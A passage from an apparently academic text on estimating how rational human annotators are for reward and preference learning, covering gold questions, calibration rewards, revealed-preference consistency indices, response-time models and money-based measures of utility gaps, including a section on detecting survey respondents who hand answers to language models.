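Most gold questions have a right answer but no stated utility gap, so a learner can measure only a person's accuracy on them. It can't separate β from the size of the gaps using accuracy alone.

If Ann and Bob answer the same gold questions, and all the questions have the same gap, the ratio of their log-odds still gives the ratio of their βs. This fails when the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the questions have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 4. Someone with a β of 1 gets 80% of them right, and someone with a β of 2 gets 87%. The log-odds of these accuracies are 1.4 and 1.9, so the second person's β appears to be only a third higher when it is actually twice as high. A learner needs only accuracy to weigh factual labels, but to infer utility gaps from error rates, it also has to know the gaps in the calibration questions.

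Very easy gold questions detect slips but don't usefully measure accuracy. Almost any positive β is enough to pass an attention check, such as an instruction to tick "strongly agree", because the gap between its options is so wide. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* points out that people who are trying hard also have momentary lapses, and that one lapse doesn't make the rest of their data bad. If Ann picks at random on 10% of questions, she fails 5% of two-option checks. A rule that excludes anyone who fails one or more of ten such checks would exclude her about 40% of the time, although she answers 90% of her questions properly.

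### How many questions a useful estimate takes

One answer to a question with a known gap gives gap² × p × (1 − p) units of Fisher information about β, where p is the chance of a right answer. An answer gives little information if the gap is tiny, because everybody guesses, or huge, because everybody is right. For a given person, the information peaks where β times the gap is 2.4 and the person is right about 92% of the time. At that gap, the standard error of β after n questions is about 1.5β/√n.

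| β × gap | Share right | Relative standard error, 20 questions | Relative standard error, 100 questions | Chance of a perfect score on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% | 41% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 34% | 15% | 18% |
| 4 | 98% | 42% | 19% | 70% |

The last column matters because the maximum-likelihood estimate after a perfect score is infinite. Even at the best difficulty, nearly one person in five would get an infinite estimate from 20 questions. Estimates from near-perfect scores are also unstable. With gaps of 1, the estimated β is 2.2 after 18 right answers out of 20 and 2.9 after 19. A prior on β prevents infinite estimates, and its influence shrinks with more data, which isn't true of a prior on unknown gaps.

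Ranking people takes more questions than many projects can include. The learner needs to ask each person about 40 well-chosen questions to show at two standard errors that Ann's β is twice Bob's, and about 550 to show that it is 20% higher.

Choosing good questions requires a rough idea of β, which the learner is trying to estimate. An adaptive test handles this by using each answer to choose the next question. For example, it can narrow the gap by one small step after each right answer and widen it by eleven steps after each wrong one. These changes balance when the person is right eleven times out of twelve, which is almost exactly the best difficulty. A learner that can't adapt can use equal numbers of questions with gaps of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. For any β from 0.5 to 2, the relative standard error with n questions is then about 2.3/√n, so the learner needs a little over twice as many questions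 as it would with ideal ones.

The learner can also detect slips from the questions with the widest gaps in that set. If Ann's β is 1 and she slips on 10% of questions, a learner that tests her only at a gap of 2.4 and ignores slips will estimate her β at about 0.8, and more questions at that gap will make it more confident in that wrong estimate.

### Dividing a budget between gold and real questions

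Every gold question uses up an answer that the learner could have spent on something it doesn't know. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best division for numerical guesses, such as prices. In their two-stage method, the learner scores people on gold questions alone and then uses the scores to combine their answers to the real questions. If people differ only in bias, the expected squared error is

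(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single guess, r is the number of people who answer each real question, and k is the number of gold questions per person. Raising k shrinks the second factor but leaves fewer answers for r. The best k is roughly the square root of the number of questions that each person answers. For 100 questions, the formulas give 9 gold questions if people differ only in bias, 12 if they differ only in noise and 15 if they differ in both. (The figures for noise come from a large-sample approximation.) What the learner still doesn't know about each person then costs about as much as losing the same number of answers again.

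A dozen questions would be far too few to measure one person's β, since the relative standard error would be at least 44%. The square-root rule works because it is meant to produce an accurate combined answer, in which errors about individuals partly cancel. A robot deciding whether to defer to Ann can't rely on that cancellation. Even in a crowd, allowing for the uncertainty of the scores helps. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers with 10 gold questions each. A selection rule that penalised uncertain reliability estimates picked fewer than ten workers and got better answers than a rule that spent the whole budget on the top scorers.

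The learner can also estimate reliability from gold and real questions together, using people's agreement on the real ones. In theory, this joint method needs far fewer gold questions. If each person answers 100 questions and there are 2,500 real questions in all, about two gold questions per person are enough. But when Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated people with biases and used a model that allowed only for noise, the joint method needed almost half the budget for gold questions and still did worse than the two-stage method. Since nobody knows in advance which errors the model leaves out, the two-stage method is usually safer.

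Their second real dataset came from 386 people who forecast the points difference in American football games. These people had no common bias but differed in how noisy their forecasts were. The answer key was a set of professional bookmakers' forecasts, so even the "known" answers were expert estimates.

### A test with calibration rewards

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested calibration rewards in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, and a reward function gave each colour a value. People could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the robot partway along one.

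For each type of feedback, the learner set four random calibration rewards and asked for feedback five times under each. It fitted β to these 20 responses, then asked for feedback five more times under a new reward it didn't know. The baselines were a learner that assumed a β of 1 and one that knew the true β. Performance was measured by regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that each learner missed.

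When people were very noisy, the learner with a fitted β did much better than the one with β fixed at 1, and nearly as well as the one given the true β. The average error in the fitted β was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three types of feedback. For comparisons, this is presumably an absolute error at low values of β, because 20 choices between two options can't determine β to within 6%.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

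In these simulations, overestimating β increased regret much more than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this.

The first proposition is that if a person never errs, the true reward is among the most likely ones whatever β the learner assumes. The proof ignores the denominator in the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the reward, and the proposition is false once we include it. Suppose one candidate reward favours x by 1 and another favours x by 2. Choosing x is always more likely under the second, even if the first is true. We can still make the weaker claim that an error-free choice is always at least as likely under the true reward as under random guessing.

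The other two propositions are sounder. A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident because it concentrates its belief on fewer rewards. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the mistake reduces the person's reward by 1, that likelihood can't exceed 37% at an assumed β of 1, or 0.7% at an assumed β of 5.

For example, suppose Ann has a β of 1 and prefers x to y by 2, so she picks x nine times out of ten. The learner starts by assigning equal probability to her preferring x by 2 and her having no preference.

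| Assumed β | Odds after ten answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 that she prefers x |
| 1 (correct) | 39 to 1 that she prefers x |
| 5 | 22 to 1 that she doesn't care |

Underestimating β fivefold makes the learner too cautious. Overestimating it fivefold makes one mistake outweigh nine correct answers, because someone with a β of 5 would almost never make that mistake.

Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact doesn't apply here, because the learner in the table can't rescale the reward. If it could have considered a gap of 0.4, it would have chosen that gap and made only a harmless error of scale. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their reward functions the same size, so their learner couldn't rescale either. In a model whose rewards can take any size, overestimating everyone's β by the same factor would do far less damage.

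They advise underestimating β when a good estimate isn't available. That is reasonable advice for interpreting feedback, but underestimates cause problems too. In their simulations, a low β made the inferred reward values less accurate, even though the robot behaved almost as well. A low β can also make a robot ignore people who know better, as when the robot in the earlier example goes ahead with its plan without asking Ann.

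Underestimating β does more harm when the learner chooses what kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people had a β of 10 for comparisons, 1 for stopping the robot and 0.1 for demonstrations. A learner that assumed 1 for all three asked the wrong questions because it underestimated how reliable comparisons were. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when β is the same for both. A noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of routes, most of which reveal little, but the learner can choose an informative pair to compare. At high β, demonstrations are more informative. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is therefore not always best.

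### When the people are biased, or real

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases that the learner didn't know about. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily, "extremal" people attended mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists overrated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. When people had both myopia and extremal bias, regret from demonstrations was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner knew the biases exactly. Each figure has a margin of about 0.1.

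Myopia is easier to handle partly because roughly the same β fits a myopic person whatever the reward, so an estimate from one reward works for another. For optimists, the best-fitting β changes with the reward. But a stable β isn't enough for a learner to do as well as one that knows the bias. With extreme myopia, β hardly varied and the Boltzmann rule fitted well, but the learner still did worse because nearly all the candidate rewards fitted the behavior equally well.

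Some of the benefit of calibration may come simply from using a lower β. For myopic demonstrators, a default of 0.5 performed much closer to the fitted value than a default of 1 did, without any calibration. A default of 5 performed worse. A test of whether calibration is worth the effort would therefore need to compare it with a low default as well as with 1.

In the user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five reward functions. The researchers made demonstrations hard by running the grid at six steps a second and letting the marker keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each route spent on each colour. Before trying to infer each reward function, the learner fitted β to the data from the other four.

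Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearer when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), where people made few errors. The 35 trials came from seven people, so if the test treated the trials as independent, the p-values are too low.

A bigger limitation is that the participants never pursued rewards of their own. The values of the colours stayed on the screen, and participants earned an hourly rate. The study measured how well people pursue a stated goal, so it gives little evidence about how well they choose when they are unsure what they want. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge assuming that one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They suggest that a learner could instead fit β to ordinary feedback by averaging over possible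 rewards, but then the estimate would depend on the prior over rewards.

### Learning a style of error

*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) used known answers to measure how each person erred, as well as how much. People in a driving simulator watched a car drive itself and turned a steering wheel to show what it should be doing. Some turned too far or not far enough, and some turned too early or too late, all of which a model with a single β would treat as noise.

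The researchers recorded 16 drives and used a path planner to calculate the best steering angle at every moment. Everyone corrected the same drives, with the first four as practice. The researchers used data from 76 people to train a neural network that describes each person's style with a short list of numbers, then uses that list to convert the person's steering into something closer to the calculated best angle. Another 42 people then did the calibration drives and taught the car a new task, driving to an orange ball without hitting obstacles.

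For these new people, the network improved the steering corrections from the calibration drives by 37.6%. Cars trained on its converted corrections reached the ball 2.1 times as often as cars trained on the raw corrections, and 2.6 times as often as cars that copied people's driving. The method helped more with people whose corrections came late. The style numbers correlated moderately with how far people over-corrected and how late they reacted, with an absolute value of about 0.5.

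This study provides better evidence for calibration than the grid study because it tested new people on a new task. But the new task closely resembled the calibration drives, most participants were students, and the method assumes that a person's style stays the same. Learning a person's whole planner from known rewards would extend the idea but require more data and more assumptions.

The method also depends on the path planner's definition of good driving. If Ann steers wide of obstacles because she dislikes near misses, the network will treat her caution as an error and remove it. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay warn in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), a pilot study with 34 people, that known answers assume a single best solution, which some tasks don't have. Their later *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (2023) predicts a driver's errors during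 the task without the optimal steering, and has the robot give feedback that helps people demonstrate better.

### Gold questions in practice

Gold questions are standard in crowdsourcing, but good ones are hard to find, since people mostly use crowds for questions they can't easily answer themselves. In *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, the answer key changed over time. The researchers labelled a small set of clear examples by hand and required workers to get at least 70% of them right. They then revised or removed questions that workers kept failing or successfully challenged. To get more gold questions, they added ordinary questions on which all three annotators had agreed, as the crowdsourcing company recommended, but these only measure agreement with other workers.

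Pass marks are also crude when there are few questions. With ten two-option questions and a pass mark of 70%, 17% of people who click at random pass, and 12% of people who are right 80% of the time fail. Raising the pass mark would exclude more random clickers but also more honest workers.

Workers can learn to recognise gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes how workers notice and flag questions that come up repeatedly when the pool is small. Someone who recognises the gold questions can answer them carefully and guess on the rest. If 10 of 100 questions are gold, this person scores 100% on those 10, and the learner completely trusts the other 90 answers, which are guesses. The company in the captions project never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so the supply of gold questions limited how much work each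 person could do.

Developers who collect preferences for language models can use their own researchers' answers as the answer key. In one project from Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labellers 77% of the time. If each question had two options, one of them right, and everyone erred independently, each researcher would be right 84% of the time and the labellers 90%. A perfect labeller would then score only 84% against one researcher's answers. A few points of sampling error could reverse the order of researchers and labellers, but anyone who grades annotators against a colleague's opinions should measure the colleague's reliability too.

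### Annotators who hand the work to a language model

Gold questions and attention checks no longer reliably catch careless people, who can have a language model answer for them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated survey-taker built on OpenAI's o4-mini, a much weaker model than today's best. The survey-taker passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It remembered its earlier answers, kept to an assigned age, income and education, and typed with plausible mistakes.

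Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this work overstates the danger and conflates distinct risks. One author works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* that the danger depends heavily on the platform. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests flagged neither agents nor people, and others flagged more than 16% of the people. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents flagged ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

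The most effective test used typing patterns rather than the content of the answers. The tests never caught one agent whose designer had full knowledge of them, but it took nearly three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Such costs may well fall. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their tests may miss people who use a language model for only some of their answers. This is common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which up to 24% of participants used one after being asked not to.

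Stricter screening can increase survey error by removing genuine respondents along with fake ones. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compared three ways of removing fake respondents and found that matching people to voter records had this effect.

For a learner that estimates β, an annotator who uses a language model is more dangerous than one who clicks at random. The random clicker fails the gold questions and gets a β near zero, but the annotator using a language model passes them, so the learner assigns a high β and gives great weight to preferences that no person may actually hold. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) observe in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently and at length without ever having used any. A gold question about a fact can't detect this,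 because the agent can answer it correctly without any such experience.

### Can a question of value have a known answer?

The learner can look up the true value of a price, but there is no true answer to whether a gentle reply is better than a blunt one unless somebody decides which is better.

One way round this is to ask a question whose answer hardly anyone would dispute. *QAScore* (2022) had people rate computer-generated questions about a text, mixing 11 ordinary questions with 9 control items, including repeats and deliberately damaged versions. A careful rater should score a question above its damaged version, whatever their taste. We therefore know which one they should prefer but not by how much, so the test yields an accuracy, not a β. Controls also took up 45% of each task. The test mostly detects slips if the damage is obvious, but some people may not mind damage that is subtle.

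Developers can also write the answer key themselves. This works when annotators are applying the developers' rules, such as a definition of abuse, because the correct answer is whatever the rules imply. It fails when the aim is to learn what annotators value. If developers mark the gentle answer as better, Bob may choose the blunt one because he was careless or because he prefers bluntness, and the learner will give him a low β either way. The key is then a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

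A calibration reward avoids this by specifying what everyone should value. If Ann adopts the reward, her score also rules out the negated planner, which would make her avoid points. But her play alone can't show that she adopted it, because a low score may mean either that she is careless or that she doesn't care about the points.

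## Adding consistency tests, response times and money

A learner that can't give Ann a reward to pursue can still check whether her choices contradict one another. If they do, she made a mistake or her tastes changed, because no fixed reward would lead an error-free person to make all those choices. The check needs no answer key, no other annotators and no assumption about the form of the noise.

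### A contradiction between two budgets

Suppose Ann spends €20 a week on coffee and tea, and the prices change from one week to the next.

| | Coffee | Tea | Ann's basket | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €2 | €1 | 8 coffees, 4 teas | €20 | €19 |
| Week 2 | €1 | €2 | 6 coffees, 7 teas | €20 | €16 |

In week 1, Ann could have bought the second basket and kept €1, so she seems to prefer the first. In week 2, she could have bought the first basket and kept €4, so she seems to prefer the second. If she always prefers more to less, no ranking of the baskets makes both purchases her best choice.

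The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles like this one, however many baskets they involve. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys the axiom exactly when a person who always wants more could have made all of them by maximising a single utility function. The theorem assumes nothing else about what the person values.

Because the axiom gives only a pass or a fail, Afriat also proposed an efficiency index, which shrinks every budget by the same percentage until no contradiction remains. If Ann's budgets shrink by just over 5%, she can't afford the second basket in week 1, so her purchase that week no longer implies that she prefers the first. Her score is 0.95. The €4 she could have kept in week 2 doesn't affect the score, because removing one of the two conflicting preferences is enough to remove the contradiction. Echenique, Lee and Shum,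 in *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, instead count the money that a trader could extract from someone whose choices contradict each other this way. For Ann, that is €1 from week 1 plus the €4 from week 2, or €5 of the €40 she spent.

Both indices measure errors in money, so doubling every reward leaves them unchanged. But neither converts into a β, and both depend on which budgets the person faces. Someone who picked a random point on each of Ann's two budget lines would contradict themselves only one time in nine. A perfect score on two budgets is therefore very weak evidence that someone is rational, and scores are comparable only between people who faced similar budgets.

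### Consistency and household wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel 25 budgets each. In each round, participants divided points between two accounts, and a point usually cost more in one than in the other. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each person received payment for one of the 25 rounds.

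The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Younger people and people with high incomes or more education scored higher, and men scored slightly higher than women. The largest of these differences, about 5 percentage points, was between young and old.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. If the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. The relationship hardly changed when they also allowed for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. An unmeasured trait could still explain both the scores and the wealth, but this is decent evidence that the score captures more than skill at a computer task.

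The evidence that people have a single level of rationality is weaker. In another experiment, 624 of the same people had chosen between gambles, and other researchers had estimated how often each of them chose at random instead of by preference. That estimate had a correlation of only 0.18 with the consistency score. Both measures are noisy, which lowers the correlation, but a learner shouldn't assume that someone who makes few errors in one task will make few in another.

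### The ranking that needs the fewest swaps

Afriat's index measures inconsistency without estimating what Ann prefers. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes an index whose calculation also estimates her preferences. For any ranking of the options, the learner counts how many available options rank above the one Ann chose each time. This is the number of swaps needed to make her choice the highest-ranked option available. The learner takes the ranking that needs the fewest swaps as its estimate of Ann's preferences, and the index is the average number of swaps per choice under that ranking.

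Suppose Ann makes 100 choices. She picks x over y 45 times, y over z 45 times, and z over x 5 times, and she picks y from all three 5 times. If her true ranking is x, y, z, the last ten choices need one swap each. The next-best ranking, y, z, x, needs 45 swaps. The learner therefore concludes that Ann ranks the options x, y, z, with an index of 0.1 (10 swaps over 100 choices).

This puts x above z even though Ann never chose x when z was available. Some economists use a stricter rule that ranks z above x for that reason. In Apesteguia and Ballester's method, the 90 choices that link x to y and y to z outweigh the few that compare x with z directly.

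The index also reflects how bad a mistake is. Picking the worst of ten options counts as nine swaps, and picking the second best counts as one. An older index, which measures the share of choices the learner must discard to make the rest consistent, counts both mistakes equally.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the method recovers a person's true ranking under one main condition. For any two options, the person must choose the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Boltzmann noise and slips that occur at a constant rate both meet this condition.

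The condition can fail when people overlook good options. Suppose the yoghurt Ann would like best is on the bottom shelf, where she notices it only 20% of the time. She buys her second favourite the other 80% of the time, so the index ranks the second favourite first. The earlier example of Bob, who picks y 90% of the time although x is worth more to him, also violates the condition. Lu and Netzer extend the index to consumer budgets and find that a similar condition holds for some models of imperfect behaviour but not others.

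The learner therefore has to assume that errors never make a worse option more popular than a better one. With that assumption it can estimate a ranking and an error rate, but it still can't estimate β, because the scale ambiguity remains.

### People who are consistently mistaken

Consistency tests can't detect a mistake that a person makes every time. In the Dutch experiment, someone who always put every point in the first account would score a perfect 1, because that behaviour fits a person who values only points in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever points in the first account cost more, this person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by using the second.

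To catch such errors, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined data. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 people almost always put everything in one account, so most of the drop came from less extreme versions of the same error. The mirror test works because it assumes that people should care about the money and not which account it comes from. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though hardly anyone would object to it. When Choi and colleagues included both scores in their analysis of wealth, the stricter, combined score added no predictive power.

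A 2013 draft by Apesteguia and Ballester gives a harder case. Suppose Ann values anything she can't have today at only 70% of its worth. She takes €80 today over €100 tomorrow, but prefers €100 in 31 days to €80 in 30. Many economists would call this a bias towards the present, but her swaps index is zero because her choices follow one fixed ranking of every combination of amount and date.

The draft shows that the learner can do better by considering only rankings that treat a day's delay the same way whenever it occurs. If the data cover each delay equally and include a wide enough range of delays, the closest such ranking has Ann's long-run discount rate, without the extra penalty for waiting. But by restricting the rankings this way, the learner assumes in advance that the penalty is an error.

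Someone who always chose the worst option would also score perfectly on consistency tests, so a high score shows only that a person chooses consistently and doesn't rule out the negated planner and reward. A low score is good evidence of error if the person's tastes are stable.

### Why quick choices suggest large gaps

People usually decide faster when the decision is easy. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks as different as judging which of two numbers is larger and choosing a favourite colour, and *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) builds on it. If Ann picks x over y at once but hesitates for a long time before picking x over z, she probably thinks y is much worse than x and z only slightly worse.

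The most widely used account of this is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence about the two options builds up in small, noisy steps, moving on average towards the better option at a rate v, which equals the utility gap. The person chooses x if the total reaches the boundary at b first, and y if it reaches the one at −b first. A cautious person has a larger b and so waits for more evidence.

As Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain, the chance of each choice in this model follows the Boltzmann rule with log-odds of 2bv. So β is twice the boundary. Choices alone give only the product of b and v, which is the scale ambiguity again. But the average time to choose is

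(b/v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A higher boundary makes the person slower and a larger gap makes the person faster, so times can separate two explanations that choices can't. The table adds average times, in the model's own units, to the three explanations of why Ann picks x 88% of the time and Bob 73%.

| Explanation | Ann's average time | Bob's average time |
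|---|---|---|
| Ann is twice as careful | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Ann cares twice as much | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Ann cares four times as much, and Bob is the careful one | 0.19 | 0.92 |

A learner that records response times could easily tell these apart, if the model is right. But the model assumes that each second's evidence is equally noisy for everyone. If we multiply Bob's drift, boundary and noise by the same number, his choices and response times stay the same. Using response times therefore replaces the assumption that Ann and Bob care equally, or are equally careful, with the assumption that their evidence is equally noisy. The new assumption may be easier to defend, since it concerns how brains work rather than what people value, but neither choices nor response times can confirm it.

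### Recovering a preference without a noise distribution

Haile and colleagues' result means that if Bob's errors may have any distribution, his choices can't even show which option he prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can sometimes settle this. They assume that each time Bob chooses between x and y, he perceives some momentary gap in value between them, and that he answers faster when this gap is larger, whichever option it favors, but the learner doesn't need to know how much faster.

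Let p be the share of the time that Bob picks x. Let F(x)(t) be the share of his x choices that take no longer than t, and F(y)(t) the same for his y choices. Bob must value x at least as much as y if

(1 − p) × F(y)(t) ≤ p × F(x)(t) for every t

In other words, for any deadline the learner sets, Bob has picked x within it at least as often as he picked y. Picking x more often overall is not enough.

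The choices that Bob makes within two seconds are the ones where the momentary gap was larger than some size, though the learner doesn't know what size. If x leads among these choices, large gaps in favour of x are more common than equally large gaps in favour of y. If x leads at every deadline, this is true for gaps of every size, so the average gap can't favour y. The average gap is Bob's true utility gap, since Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that his errors average out to zero.

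In the earlier example, Bob usually sees y as slightly better but occasionally sees x as enormously better. His choices of x would be very fast and his choices of y slow. x leads with a short deadline and y leads with a long one, so the condition holds for neither option. The learner can't find out that Bob prefers x, but it doesn't wrongly conclude that he prefers y.

Lopsided errors of this kind can arise when a person's taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe such a person choosing between €1 for certain and a ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of €20. The person takes the certain euro 60% of the time, but prefers the ticket so strongly the rest of the time that its average utility is slightly higher. A learner that assumed symmetric errors would wrongly infer that the person prefers the euro.

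If the errors are symmetric, the condition always holds for the better option, so the learner loses nothing by using it. The same is true of data from standard drift-diffusion models. The main weakness is the assumption that fast choices reflect a large gap. If Bob's hand rests on the key for y, or he picks y by habit, his fast choices of y have another cause.

If errors are symmetric, response times can also rank gaps by size. Suppose Ann picks z over x 80% of the time. The momentary gap then falls below zero 20% of the time and, by symmetry, exceeds twice its average equally often. The cases where it exceeds twice its average are the fastest quarter of her choices of z, so the time that separates this quarter from the rest is how long she takes when the gap is twice its average. If the corresponding time for z against y is shorter, the gap between z and y is larger, so she prefers x to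 y. The learner can infer this without seeing her compare x with y, but only if her speed depends on the gap in the same way in both comparisons. Comparing Ann's gaps with Bob's would also require this relationship to be the same for both people.

### Adding response times to preference learning

Machine-learning researchers have recently begun to use these models for reward learning, mostly to measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Echenique and colleagues try to recover the average utility gap between two options across anonymous annotators with different tastes. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer x by 1, 30% prefer y by 4, and everyone has a β of 1. Option x gets about 52% of the votes, although y's average utility is higher by 0.5. Response times would reveal the difference in intensity, since the people who prefer y would answer about twice as fast.

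Echenique and colleagues convert each response time into a weight, add up the weighted votes, and prove that the result converges to the true average gap even if each annotator answers only once. On simulated data and a real dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, the method performed as well as one that was given the boundary. A method that used only choices stopped improving with more data because its error came from bias.

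But the method assumes that all annotators share the same boundary b. According to the paper, this amounts to giving them all the same β. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further and sets the boundaries at ½ and −½ for everybody, which makes β equal to 1, the standard assumption in reward modelling. The paper also proves that a model can't adapt to every new person's reward from preference labels alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. Both papers use response times to learn about people's tastes while holding rationality fixed.

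Part of Echenique and colleagues' method could in principle measure rationality. They estimate the shared boundary from the fastest answers, whose frequency depends mainly on the distance to the boundary and hardly at all on the utility gap. If a learner applied the same formula to all of Ann's answers, it would get her own boundary, and hence her β, even if every question had a different gap. However, the simplest version of the estimate converges slowly, and the correction that speeds it up still relies on the fastest answers, which accidental key presses and unread questions would distort most.

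*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. Its method sorts one annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger utility gaps to the faster ones. It uses only the order, so it doesn't matter whether a fast answer takes one second or ten. In simulations where about 8% of choices were errors and annotators worked at different speeds, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage.

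These response times were simulated. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement between annotators to measure preference strength. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, though they would be very easy to collect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) introduces a training objective in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned reward.

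### Speed, caution and reading time

Kaufmann and colleagues compare speeds only within each annotator because people work at different speeds. This keeps the differences between people from distorting the estimated gaps, but it also discards those differences, which a learner would need to estimate each person's β.

Methods that compare speeds across people misjudge the strength of preferences when caution varies. Suppose the learner assumes a boundary of 0.5 for everyone, but Carol is hasty and has one of 0.25. When her utility gap is 1, she picks the better option only 62% of the time, yet on average she answers as quickly as a standard annotator with a gap of about 8. The learner would mistake her haste for a strong preference. Repeating the question would expose the error, since someone with a gap of 8 would almost never change her answer, but a dataset with one answer per person has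 no repeats.

Much of the time an annotator spends on a comparison is also not spent deciding. Psychologists call this non-decision time, and Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for it. It may be a fraction of a second in a laboratory task with two pictures. But an annotator who compares two long chatbot replies may spend a minute reading and a few seconds deciding, so differences in reading speed and reply length could easily hide differences in utility. Recording when the annotator finishes reading would help, but people often decide as they read.

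Slowness is also a poor sign of care. Among the Dutch participants, the correlation between response time and consistency was only −0.08. The learner could use questions with known gaps, as in a calibration phase, to measure how each person's speed varies with the gap, though people may work at a different pace when they answer for themselves.

### Measuring gaps in money

Prices offer a unit that Ann already uses. Suppose each option has a price, and let m be the reward that Ann gets from having one more euro. Her log-odds of choosing x over y are then

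β × (utility gap − m × extra price of x)

At equal prices, Ann picks x 88% of the time. The learner raises the price of x until she picks each option half the time, which happens when x costs €4 more than the other option. The bracket is then zero, so the utility gap equals 4m, the value of €4 to her. This result doesn't depend on her β, because β multiplies the bracket and doesn't change the price at which the product is zero.

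Economists do this routinely. *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide to a statistics package, fits a model to people's choices between train journeys. Each coefficient is the rate at which a feature changes the log-odds of choosing a journey, so each contains the unknown β as a factor. Dividing the other coefficients by the price coefficient cancels β. The results imply that travellers would pay about €26 to save an hour of travel time, €5 to avoid a change of trains, and €14 for a more comfortable class.

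This works within one person if a euro is worth the same to her throughout the range of prices and she attends to prices as carefully as to everything else. It also assumes her valuations in euros are sound, but the anchoring experiment described earlier suggests they may not be.

### Why a euro doesn't make people comparable

Suppose Bob picks x 73% of the time at equal prices and 50% of the time when x costs €2 more. Each extra euro therefore lowers his log-odds of picking x by 0.5, the same as for Ann. But this figure is β times m, and the learner can't tell how much comes from each.

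| Assumption | Ann's β | Ann's utility gap | Bob's β | Bob's utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A euro matters equally to both | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A euro matters twice as much to Bob | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

In the first row, Ann and Bob are equally careful, but Ann cares twice as much about the difference between x and y. In the second row, they care equally about that difference, but Ann is twice as careful. Each person's choices and the prices they will pay are the same in both rows.

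The second row is quite plausible if Bob is poorer. A system that gave x to whoever would pay most for it would favour Ann, even if Bob would benefit just as much. The learner could try to correct for this by assuming that the value of a euro is inversely proportional to income. If Ann earns twice as much as Bob, this gives the second row. The assumption is common in economics, but people with the same income can value money very differently, and the learner can't check the correction against choices like these.

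### Scale and taste in economics

Economists who study choices between products or travel routes have argued about the same ambiguity for decades. They call β the "scale" and the relative importance of different features "taste".

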